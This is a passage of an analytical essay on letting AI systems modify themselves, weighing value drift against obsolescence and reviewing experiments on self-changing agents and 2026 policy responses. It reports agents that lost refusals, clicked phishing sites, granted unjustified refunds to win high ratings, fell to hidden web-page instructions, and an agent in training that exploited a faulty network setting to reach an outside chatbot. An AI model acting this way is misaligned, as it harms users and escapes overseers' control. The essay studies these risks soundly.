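Hanson has since come to see competition as a possible cure for cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let capitalism run the world of AIs, where it could select among cultures strongly enough to end drift. People could prevent this if they loved AIs enough to shield them from the market, or feared them enough to bind them by law to human culture. *The End of Culture* also suggests that human societies steer their culture deliberately, through better governance and values that give more weight to long-term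 survival. He admits that changing people's values would be the hardest part.

A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* objected that the obvious adaptation for AI cultures would be to leave humans out. Hanson's proposal addresses maladaptation but could make value drift worse, because it selects cultures that last, and a culture can last without valuing anything that people value now.

Removing competition is also risky. A commenter on *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition*, an essay about letting people work out their values without having to compete at the same time, argues that today's standards of reasoning spread largely because societies that lacked them were conquered or fell behind. Without such pressure, a society might return to worse reasoning and then ask its AIs to lock in its beliefs. The commenter guesses that such failures could easily destroy more than half of the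 future's potential value. If this argument is right, a society may need some rivalry to keep its reasoning sound, even though that rivalry also changes its values.

### The risk of standing still

A society that wanted to be certain of keeping its values might have to stop technological change as well as philosophy, because new technology creates cases that old values don't settle, as the trickle valve did for the ban on disconnections. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could avoid such cases by halting technological and social progress altogether. But depending on when it stopped, it might be unable to leave Earth "before its doom".

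Small risks add up for a society that stands still just as they do for an agent that keeps modifying itself. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation is r, and each year's risk is independent, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r)^n

With an annual risk r of 0.1%, a society has a 90% chance of surviving a century, about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years. It has a chance of surviving forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. If the risk started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its current level each year, that chance would be about 90%.

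*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, models how economic growth affects existential risk. In the model, the risk at any moment depends on the level of technology and on how much consumption people give up for safety. Faster growth can raise the risk in the short run, but it also shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage carries a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of disaster is 18% if the stage lasts 200 years and 9.5% if it lasts 100.

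Growth also makes people richer. They then gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Under a good policy, the risk may first rise and then fall towards zero. If growth stopped partway, the society would remain exposed to a risk that further growth could have reduced.

The argument assumes that spending on safety works, that governments choose roughly the right amount, and that the danger comes mainly from having a technology and much less from how fast it is developed. If rushing causes accidents that a slower society would avoid, speeding up can increase the total risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that faster growth can be harmful when policy fails badly enough or when speed itself adds enough danger. A society that stopped inventing could also keep making its existing technology safer, in which case its yearly risk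 would not stay constant.

Growth can create dangers that a static society would never face. Suppose a society can stop now, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, or continue through 50 years at 1% and then reach a state with almost no risk. If it continues, its chance of surviving is about 61%. If it stops, its chance of surviving the next 200 years is higher, at 82%, but its chance of surviving any period longer than about 500 years is lower. If the dangerous period lasted 150 years instead of 50, the chance of surviving it would be 22%, and stopping would be the better choice even over 1,000 years. Stopping would be better still for a society that did so early enough to face only rare natural disasters.

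The model is a case against halting technology, but it doesn't show whether values should change. The people in it keep the same preferences throughout and change their spending only because they get richer. A society could in principle keep its values while developing technology, if its institutions could apply those values to each new situation. If it could protect its values only by halting technology when the yearly risk was 0.1%, those values would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, even if nobody ever changed their mind.

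## What experiments on self-changing AI agents have found

Since 2025, several teams have tested agents built on large language models, let them change themselves, and then tested them again. Most of the teams measured safety, for example how often an agent refuses a harmful request. A few looked at the values an agent states or acts on.

### Changes to weights, notes, workflows and tools

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, made the broadest comparison. They let agents change their weights, memory, workflow (the series of steps an agent follows) or tools, and looked for unintended harm.

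A model can change its own weights by setting itself problems, such as coding exercises, and learning from its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested was less safe after such training, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. When they trained two models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. After another agent learned to use a computer by practising on tasks it had failed, it stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it used to avoid.

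Memory had a large effect on safety even when the weights stayed the same. A coding agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote notes on the strategies that had succeeded. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs and 54.4% when given the notes. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The original agent had no notes, so some of the change could come from the extra text rather than from anything the agent had learned.

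For workflows, the team used a program that revises an agent's steps to make it better at coding. The original workflow had a single step that produced an answer. After 20 rounds of revision, the best workflow produced three answers separately and then chose among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The last step favoured the most detailed answer, which tends to do the most damage when the request is for malicious software, even though nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous. The agent was already unsafe before the revisions, since it complied with more than half of the attacks.

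The results on tools are harder to interpret. In each of 25 cases, an agent first got a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive of files, and could write a tool for it. It then got a similar task in which carelessness could be dangerous, for example because the archive might contain a file designed to overwrite something important. Agents built on eight different models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. But the researchers did not test agents that had to start afresh on the second task, and these might have written equally careless code. In a separate test, agents considered adopting public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.28% of it. This shows that agents are bad at checking what they take in, a serious weakness if they modify themselves, but not that their values changed.

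### Learning from good reviews

An agent can also become less safe by learning to repeat what earned good feedback. Shao and colleagues prepared 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. None of the models behaved unsafely without the records, but with them, leading models did what had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

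Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave a test of the same design to 11 newer models in a report dated February 2026. They also tried adding a reminder to put safety first. Averaged over the models, the shares of unsafe responses were:

| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
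| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The effect of memory varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory, so at least one model could read the misleading records without following them. With memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% unsafe responses in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Each field had only ten cases, so one case moves a model's score by ten percentage points, and an AI model judged the responses.

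The researchers wrote the records, so these tests show how a misleading memory affects an agent, but not how often an agent would form one on its own. A simulation by Shao and colleagues comes closer. They had a customer-service agent deal with simulated users for 100 rounds and checked its safety every ten. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. A reviewer who tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The collapse was sudden, unlike the gradual decline in the models that retrained themselves, and a rule that limits the average pace of change would give little warning of it.

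### Agents that became harder to trick

In a different experiment, Liu and colleagues found that self-modification did no harm and may have helped. They used OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model run commands, handle files and browse the web for its user. An OpenClaw agent takes its basic instructions from a "SOUL" file, which it can edit. The team let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, then measured how easily hidden instructions on web pages could trick them.

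The test consisted of 30 attacks. Some hid commands in the code of pages that looked like part of the agent's own platform. Others imitated banks, hospitals or job sites and pressed the agent to hand over its passwords. Four models were each tested with an original SOUL file and again with one an agent had revised on Moltbook. With the revised file, successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for one model, 7 to 4 for another, 11 to 10 for a third and 1 to 0 for the last.

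The two smaller improvements are each a difference of one attack. All four models used the same revised file, which an agent running on one of them had written. For the other three, the experiment therefore tested instructions written by another model's agent rather than self-modification. The team also tested only the SOUL file, though OpenClaw agents store what they learn in logs, notes, code and skill files as well.

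Liu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the improvement. The agents had spent two days reading Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were warnings to be careful with safety. The team attributes this emphasis to human influence on the site. In the customer-service simulation, the agent had learned from a user who rewarded an unjustified refund. In both cases the agent's behavior shifted toward what it had learned from its surroundings, which suggests that self-changing agents may not have a general rate of drift. A water AI might become more careful if it learned from public-health engineers, but might not if it learned from monthly cost reports.

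Agents whose original SOUL file put security first mostly preferred to leave it unchanged, while those with moderately cautious or trusting files were more willing to rewrite them, at least when they ran on the more capable models.

### Revising stated values

Refusing fewer requests could come from lost skill as easily as from changed values. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked at values more directly by letting agents rewrite a description of themselves. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where agents died if they ran out of water. Each agent had a profile that listed its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. It had a permanent copy of the original and a second copy that it could edit when it stopped to reflect. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless.

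In three short runs, only 8 of 75 agents changed their profiles. The runs differed in how much an agent had to experience before it could reflect. Five of the eight were in the run that required the least experience, two were in the middle run and one was in the run that required the most. In nine longer runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which were promises not to deceive themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

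Some ruthless characters added rules that protected others. Their experience in the desert could have led them to do this, but the model's training to be helpful may also have influenced how it played the role, or the request to compare an old profile with a new one may have prompted it to write a story of moral growth. Ng and colleagues assigned every agent a character, so they could not tell these explanations apart. They also had no comparison group of agents that couldn't edit their profiles. Agents that died early never got the chance to revise theirs, which further skews the results.

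The study also shows that measures of value change can easily mislead. In one run, a simple count showed the ruthless characters gaining nine boundaries, but the gain fell to one after the team merged close paraphrases and removed rules unrelated to protecting anyone. Ng and colleagues warn that even a real edit to a profile doesn't show that the agent holds the new value or will act on it, and the same is true of the prompts in Stroganov's experiment.

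In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) tested whether written values affect what an agent does. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions. At the start of each session, an agent read a short statement of values based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. One statement favoured openness to change and told the agent to prefer bold rewrites. Another favoured the opposing value, conservation, and told the agent to reuse proven methods. A third favoured self-enhancement and a fourth favoured self-transcendence. Other agents read either that they had no values or irrelevant text of about the same length. The researchers ran each version ten times on each of six tasks and restored the original statement before every session.

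Across all six tasks, a randomly chosen run with the openness statement would beat one with no values statement about 69% of the time, and a run with the conservation statement would do so about 37% of the time. Agents told to be open to change also wrote longer and more complex programs, which reviewers on two of the tasks rated as harder to maintain.

In a follow-up on one task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, the agents could revise their values as they worked. The average score with the openness statement fell from 571,927 to 557,242, and with the conservation statement it rose from 511,544 to 536,851. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank to about a third of its size. The average across all six groups hardly changed, from about 548,000 with fixed values to 546,000 with revisable ones.

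Revision thus helped agents that started with unhelpful values and hurt those that started with good ones. If the same held elsewhere, designers confident in their chosen values would do better to keep them fixed, while those who feared they had chosen badly might allow revision, accepting a slightly worse result to guard against a very bad one. But the experiment covered only one task, and the "values" were styles of working. Liang and colleagues measured how well the programs performed and did not test whether the agents remained safe. The revised statements grew to several times their original length and mostly became specific to the task, so they may have turned into technical notes.

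### Restoring part of an agent

Tallam tested a rollback that restored only the most visible part of an agent, its self-description. The agent started with a self-description with instructions to be careful and admit uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and the agent then stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place.

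A second model scored the agent's answers to five difficult workplace questions, such as whether to release a security patch when information was missing. The score for decisiveness was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the edited one, with or without the memories. After the original description returned, the score was still 5.4. The proportion of the shift that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

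The agent also now matched its own description poorly, scoring 3.6 on that measure, down from 7.0. Someone who checked only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

The test was small and did not include an agent that kept its careful description throughout while serving the same impatient users. Such an agent might have become just as decisive, in which case the leftover shift would come from the users' preferences and have little to do with the edit. It is also debatable whether the shift counts as drift, since the agent had good evidence that its users wanted quick answers.

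Tallam ran a second test with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that neither model had written. This time, Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer. After the original description was restored, 78% of the difference remained on average for GPT-4o-mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But any change to the text a model reads may alter its answers, and the test did not include an agent with its original description restored and its memories cleared. Tallam acknowledges that the test therefore cannot separate the lasting influence of the memories from a general effect of giving the model more text.

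If an agent's weights stay the same, restoring its memories along with its description should work almost perfectly because, as Tallam points out, the model then receives exactly the same input as before. But the agent also loses everything useful it has learned since. If a city fully restored last year's water AI, the system would be as cautious as it was then, but it would not know about the pumps installed since.

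A repair that keeps the new knowledge would be better, but the repairs Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the revised workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%, compared with 36.3% at the start. Extra safety training for a model that had retrained itself raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its original level. These were simple first attempts, and better methods may recover more.

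Information also spreads within an agent. Suppose the water AI saves a bad note about low pressure in the hill district, uses it to write a pumping rule and then builds the rule into a tool. Deleting the note leaves the rule and the tool in place. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on repairing this kind of problem. Most of the research they reviewed deals with keeping bad information out or blocking harmful actions as they occur. They argue that to show a repair has worked, researchers would have to let the agent keep changing afterwards and check that the problem didn't return.

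### Whether isolated agents must become less safe

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that a society of AI agents will inevitably become less safe if it evolves continuously and in complete isolation from human input.

They describe the society at round t by a probability distribution Pₜ over everything its agents might write. Another distribution, π*, gives the probabilities that human safety standards would assign. Their measure of how unsafe the society has become is a standard distance between the two,

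D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) · log( π*(z) / Pₜ(z) )

where the sum runs over every possible output z. The distance is large when the agents have almost stopped producing things that a safe society would often produce.

In each round, the agents generate a limited number of outputs, perhaps filter them by their own current standards, and retrain on what remains. Human standards have no influence after the start. It follows from a basic theorem of information theory that

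I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where Θₜ stands for the agents' parameters and I measures how much they reveal about the human standard. A copy of a copy can't contain more information about the original than the first copy did.

The inequality alone doesn't prove that safety declines, because it allows the amount of information to stay the same. The argument also depends on sampling. If one output in 1,000 contains a warning that matters only in rare emergencies, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of including no such warning. Nothing in that round's training would then preserve the warning. Over many rounds, rare but important behaviour could disappear.

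This is a good reason not to train agents only on their own latest outputs. But the assumptions leave out many simple precautions. An isolated society could keep its original training examples and mix them into every round, or compare each new version with a saved copy of the first. The argument does not cover such a system, and it applies little to agents that regularly receive outside information, as the water AI would from laboratory tests and residents' complaints.

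Wang and colleagues support the theory with observations from Moltbook, where they saw agents adopt shared false beliefs, gradually abandon their safeguards and fall into repetitive loops. But if Liu and colleagues are right that people influence much of what appears there, Moltbook provides examples of these failures but can't be used to test a claim about societies without human input. For the same reason, the improvement that Liu and colleagues measured doesn't refute the claim.

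### Measuring gains and harm together

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report both the gains and the risks of letting an agent change, from the same runs. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, improve its answers to 189 tasks in up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the model received an assessment of its answer and instructions for improving it, but its weights didn't change.

To detect drift, the team built a Goal Drift Index, which compares the current answer with the first one in four ways:

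GDI = 0.38 · (meaning) + 0.29 · (statistical pattern) + 0.21 · (format) + 0.12 · (vocabulary)

Each term measures how far the answers have moved in that respect. The team used human-labelled examples to set the weights and an upper limit of 0.44 for the index. A run stopped if the index passed this limit, the answer broke all of its set rules, the model seemed likely to undo its earlier gains, or the model was no longer improving.

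| Task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The model improved a good deal and broke no rules on tasks where a test could check its answers. It improved much less on truthfulness, where all the violations occurred, more than half of them fabrications. A likely reason is that a more fluent answer can look better without being more accurate. Most of the improvement came in the early cycles, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest that stopping after five to seven cycles would keep most of the benefit while limiting drift.

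These figures may overstate how much the safeguards helped. The team didn't test the model without them, so nobody knows how much worse it would have done. The limit stopped any run that passed it, which partly explains the low average drift. The index measures changes in text, so correcting a wrong answer can also count as drift. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which the model settled down, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

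The other studies measured either the benefits or the risks of self-modification, but not both. Liang and colleagues measured performance but not safety. The main results of Shao and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues cover safety and do not include how much the agents' work improved. Tallam, and Ng and colleagues, tracked changes in character but did not assess whether the changes were useful. We therefore cannot tell, for example, whether the coding agent's notes improved its repairs enough to justify the fall in refusals.

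### How often ordinary change goes wrong

Tests designed to mislead an agent, such as the prepared records of good reviews and the hidden malicious code, can show that harm is possible but not how common it is in normal use. The models that retrained themselves, the revised workflow and the coding agent's notes are better evidence about ordinary change, because those agents were only trying to get better at harmless work. Safety fell in every case. But Shao and colleagues tested one workflow and one set of notes, and most of the models that retrained themselves were small. The models' training rewarded success at the task and included nothing to preserve safety.

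Chen and colleagues write that when an agent keeps whatever worked, it has evidence that the change was useful in one situation but none that it will be safe in others. They call this only a "possible mechanism" of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. They also criticise testing an agent at only one point in time, since it may block an attack then and still keep the memory that made it vulnerable.

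To estimate a rate, researchers would have to follow many agents through months of ordinary work under changing conditions, alongside copies that were not allowed to change. In these experiments, the fixed agent took the same test or worked on the same task as the changing one, and nothing happened in the meantime to make its knowledge or methods outdated, so it lost nothing by staying the same. The studies of ageing models measured that loss, but in other systems, and they did not check whether the updated versions were less safe.

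## How the two risks are weighed in decisions about recursive self-improvement

Companies and governments have to decide how far to let AI improve itself, though no one has yet measured both risks in the same system. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what the decision depends on.

### A break-even model

Suppose the city must either freeze the water AI or let it rewrite itself, and will judge the result after 20 periods. The AI's worth at the start is 1. If the city freezes it, the AI loses 3% of its remaining worth in each period as the climate, the pipes and the residents change. It ends with a worth of

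0.97^20 ≈ 0.54

If the AI rewrites itself, it keeps its full worth but has a 1% chance in each period of corrupting its values. By the compounding formula, it is still sound at the end with probability

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If a corrupted AI does harm equal to H times the AI's full worth, rewriting has an expected worth of 0.82 − 0.18H. This is higher than the 0.54 expected from freezing as long as H is below about 1.5. If the AI is worth $100 million to the city, freezing is the better choice only if a corrupted version would do more than about $150 million of harm.

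Now suppose reviewers catch and completely undo three quarters of the corruptions. The lasting risk falls to 0.25% per period, the AI stays sound with probability 0.95, and the threshold rises to about 8.3. In general, if f is the frozen AI's final worth and s is the chance that the self-modifying one stays sound, rewriting is better when

H < (s − f)/(1 − s)

| Assumption | Frozen AI's final worth | Chance the self-modifying AI stays sound | Harm above which freezing is better |
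|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Frozen AI loses 5% per period | 0.36 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| Frozen AI loses 1% per period | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Chance of corruption is 2% per period | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Reviewers undo three quarters of corruptions | 0.54 | 0.95 | 8.3 |

People who disagree about self-modification often disagree about the rate of obsolescence or the rate of drift. Those who think a fixed program can learn most of what it needs expect a low rate of obsolescence. If a frozen water AI that kept revising its forecasts lost only 1% per period, the city would have reason to let it rewrite itself only if even a corrupted AI would be of some use. Omohundro expects a low rate of drift, while Yudkowsky expects a high one until the AI can check its changes properly.

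The harm from a corrupted agent, H, affects the decision most when it is extreme. If H were 1,000, rewriting would be worthwhile only if the chance of corruption were below about 1 in 44,000 per period. People can therefore agree on both rates and still reach opposite conclusions if some picture a bad summer of water shortages and others picture an AI seizing power.

They also disagree about whether reviewers can find and reverse errors. The figure of 8.3 is based on the assumption that repair is complete, but in experiments by Shao and colleagues, repairs restored only part of the lost safety.

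Among other simplifications, the model counts only the AI's worth at the end and assumes that a frozen AI becomes less useful but never harmful. If the frozen AI's outdated chlorine doses made people ill, so that its final worth was −1, the threshold would be about 10. The threshold also depends on the length of time. With the original rates, it is 2 for a single period but only 0.5 for 100 periods, because the chance of corruption keeps rising but a frozen AI can't lose more than its whole worth.

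### Testing for a bias towards the present

With so little evidence, people can easily choose numbers that favour whatever they already have. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, believes that the present level is at least close to the best one and ought to be able to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

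Suppose the water AI may revise its procedures once a month, and the council opposes letting it do so every week. The test is to ask the councillors whether they would also oppose limiting it to one revision every three months. If they would, they need a reason to think that a month is about right. For example, reviewers may need four weeks to check each revision. If their only reason is that the AI has always made monthly revisions, they probably have status quo bias.

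Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal test". In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe therapy would raise intelligence by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless they undo the therapy. Few people would want to undo it, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

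This version works less well for self-modification. The water AI might rewrite its planning code to make up for failing sensors, and the city might not want the old code back after replacing the sensors. But by then the city would have watched the new code run for years, so it could reasonably keep a rewrite that it would have been right to refuse before anyone knew how the code would behave. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming that the therapy is safe.

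A more general objection is that people can reverse some decisions but not others. A city that freezes its AI this year can let it change next year, but it may be unable to restore an AI that has corrupted its own values and resists correction. Bostrom and Ord agree that risk and transition costs can be good reasons to leave things alone, and their test only requires people to state those reasons.

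Keeping a choice open can be very valuable. Suppose a corrupted AI would do harm of 2, and the city thinks the chance of corruption is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8% per period. Letting the AI rewrite itself at once has an expected value of about 0.48, and freezing it permanently has an expected value of 0.54. If the city could learn the true risk by testing an isolated copy for one period, it could freeze the AI during the test and then allow rewriting only if the risk was low. This would have an expected value of about 0.70.

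That argument supports a pause if people learn something from it. If the test reveals nothing, the city loses 3% of the AI's value and gains nothing. Leaving the AI unchanged can also do permanent harm. It might drain an aquifer by following an outdated rainfall forecast, and people can die waiting for a better technology.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die of something, and superintelligence might bring medicine that greatly extends their lives. These deaths are central to the paper, which considers the harm of waiting as well as the risk of building superintelligence.

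The basic reasoning is about life expectancy. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, building it gains them years on average unless the chance that it kills everyone at once is above about 97%. Waiting may still be better, because safety research may reduce the danger in the meantime. But about 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay saves more life than it loses only if it lowers that chance by more than roughly 0.6 percentage points.

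Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

These conclusions depend on counting only people who are already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss than a delay of a few years, and much smaller risks of extinction justify waiting. A long delay would still expose a society to whatever risk it faces each year while it waits. Bostrom's paper is about superintelligence in general, so it applies to recursive self-improvement only to the extent that people would reach superintelligence that way.

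### What the companies say

Salib forecast that AIs would hold back from improving themselves, but companies and governments currently make that decision. Anthropic discusses both risks and describes the possible benefits of AI that builds AI, especially in science and health care. It reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems. It also reports results from a recurring test in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

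The main risk it identifies in change is that the rare misalignment seen today could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It also acknowledges that well-aligned models might solve the problem, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. It describes this as one of its least certain points.

Anthropic thinks that slowing AI development would probably be good if it worked, but that it could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. It expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less, because it would mainly change who is in front. Verification would be hard, since training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly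 continued could take the lead.

This reasoning involves a different kind of loss from the break-even model, where the city loses if the frozen water AI gets worse and nobody gains. If Anthropic stands still, a competitor gains customers, so the world loses only if that competitor is less careful or less able. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a condition for pausing that nobody can yet meet. It also gives a reason to think the world could accept a delay, since it expects major changes as people learn to use existing models, even if the models don't improve. One model, for instance, found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in a few weeks, faster than people could fix them.

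OpenAI has paused work after a safety incident. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains how the company handles its most capable models during research, use by staff and public release. According to a 2026 日本時事新聞 report on these safety measures, the pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in training found a faulty setting in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours.

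OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added two separate layers of blocking. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone must still decide to give that order.

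The pause and the document mainly address the risk of change. They concern models that escape their limits during training, though an agent can do this without rewriting anything. The pause also caused little loss under the break-even model. If a period is one year, an AI that loses 3% per period loses about 0.09% in eleven days. A pause of several years would be a much harder decision.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that people who defend computer systems have a temporary advantage, because AI can help them find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Delay could waste this advantage, but in the same document OpenAI also wants companies and governments to pace development so that safety keeps up.

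The two companies disagreed about the need for a pause even before September. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that when OpenAI halted some training in August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. In the model's terms, Anthropic was claiming a lower rate of uncorrected errors.

### What politicians propose

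President Trump has stressed the risk of standing still. Condon reports that he refused to put "brakes" on AI in September because the United States was well ahead of China and he meant to keep it there. Like Anthropic's, this argument is about losing a lead, and it doesn't address how much risk the lead is worth.

Several proposals in Congress put the risk of change first. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary contains no estimate of what people would lose during the pause.

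That bill bans AI that reaches a certain level of ability, and its summary does not mention recursive self-improvement. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the magazine Reason (November 2026), reports that Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and described it as a priority for the next Congress. This ban also responds to the risk of change, but it would give up less than a general pause because people could keep improving AI. *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, in Common Dreams (2026), reports that Representative Ro Khanna announced a separate bill in September that included a temporary ban on "recursive AI".

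In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI. The transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), includes a quotation from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It said that how far the process would go was highly uncertain, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement.

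The institute also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists the agreement's main subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Including beneficial use acknowledges that AI has something to offer, but Burnham warns about the risk of change without weighing it against the harm that delay could cause.

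### Stopping self-improvement without stopping updates

A ban on recursive self-improvement could still let developers retrain a model on recent data, correct its goals and replace it with a better one. If the city forbade the water AI to rewrite itself but let engineers update it every spring, the city would avoid much of the loss that comes from leaving the AI unchanged.

The engineers would be slower than the AI and would also make mistakes. Suppose their delays reduce the AI's worth by 1% per period, and their updates have a 0.1% chance per period of corrupting its values. After 20 periods, the AI has a 0.98 probability of being sound, in which case its worth is 0.82. Relying on the engineers is better than freezing the AI unless a corrupted version would do harm of more than about 13. It is better than unchecked self-modification if the harm would exceed about 0.1, and better than self-modification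 with the reviewers described earlier if the harm would exceed about 5.

The 2026 measures differ in whose changes to AI they restrict. OpenAI's pause stopped its staff from training its most capable models, whether people or AI had designed the improvements. The general pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would also stop developers. Casar's narrower ban targets AI that builds better AI. Burnham's principle is about who remains in control, so by itself it would not stop people or AI from making updates.

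The distinction is hard to turn into law because people and AI now do the work together. A ban on updates that AI helped make would cover nearly everything Anthropic does, while a ban limited to AI that designs its successor entirely alone would stop nothing yet, since people still choose the goals. A legislator might instead require a person to approve every change to a model's training. But Anthropic reports that its typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review has become a bottleneck. If the time for review stayed the same, reviewers could give each line only one eighth as much attention as before. Their approval could then satisfy the law without giving people much control.

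### Staged change with independent checks

Many researchers and companies favour a middle course, letting an AI change only in stages and only after someone else has checked each change. An October 2026 survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divides each improvement cycle into four steps, in which the system diagnoses a weakness, proposes changes, evaluates them and puts the accepted ones into use. The water AI might notice that the hill district loses pressure every August, propose three new pumping rules, test them in a simulation and install the best.

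Checks can come at any of these steps. The city could test the new rule on a copy of the AI that controls no pumps, then use it in one district for a summer before extending it to the whole city. At each stage, people who did not design the rule would decide whether to proceed. They would look for side effects as well as the intended gain, and keep a complete copy of the previous version.

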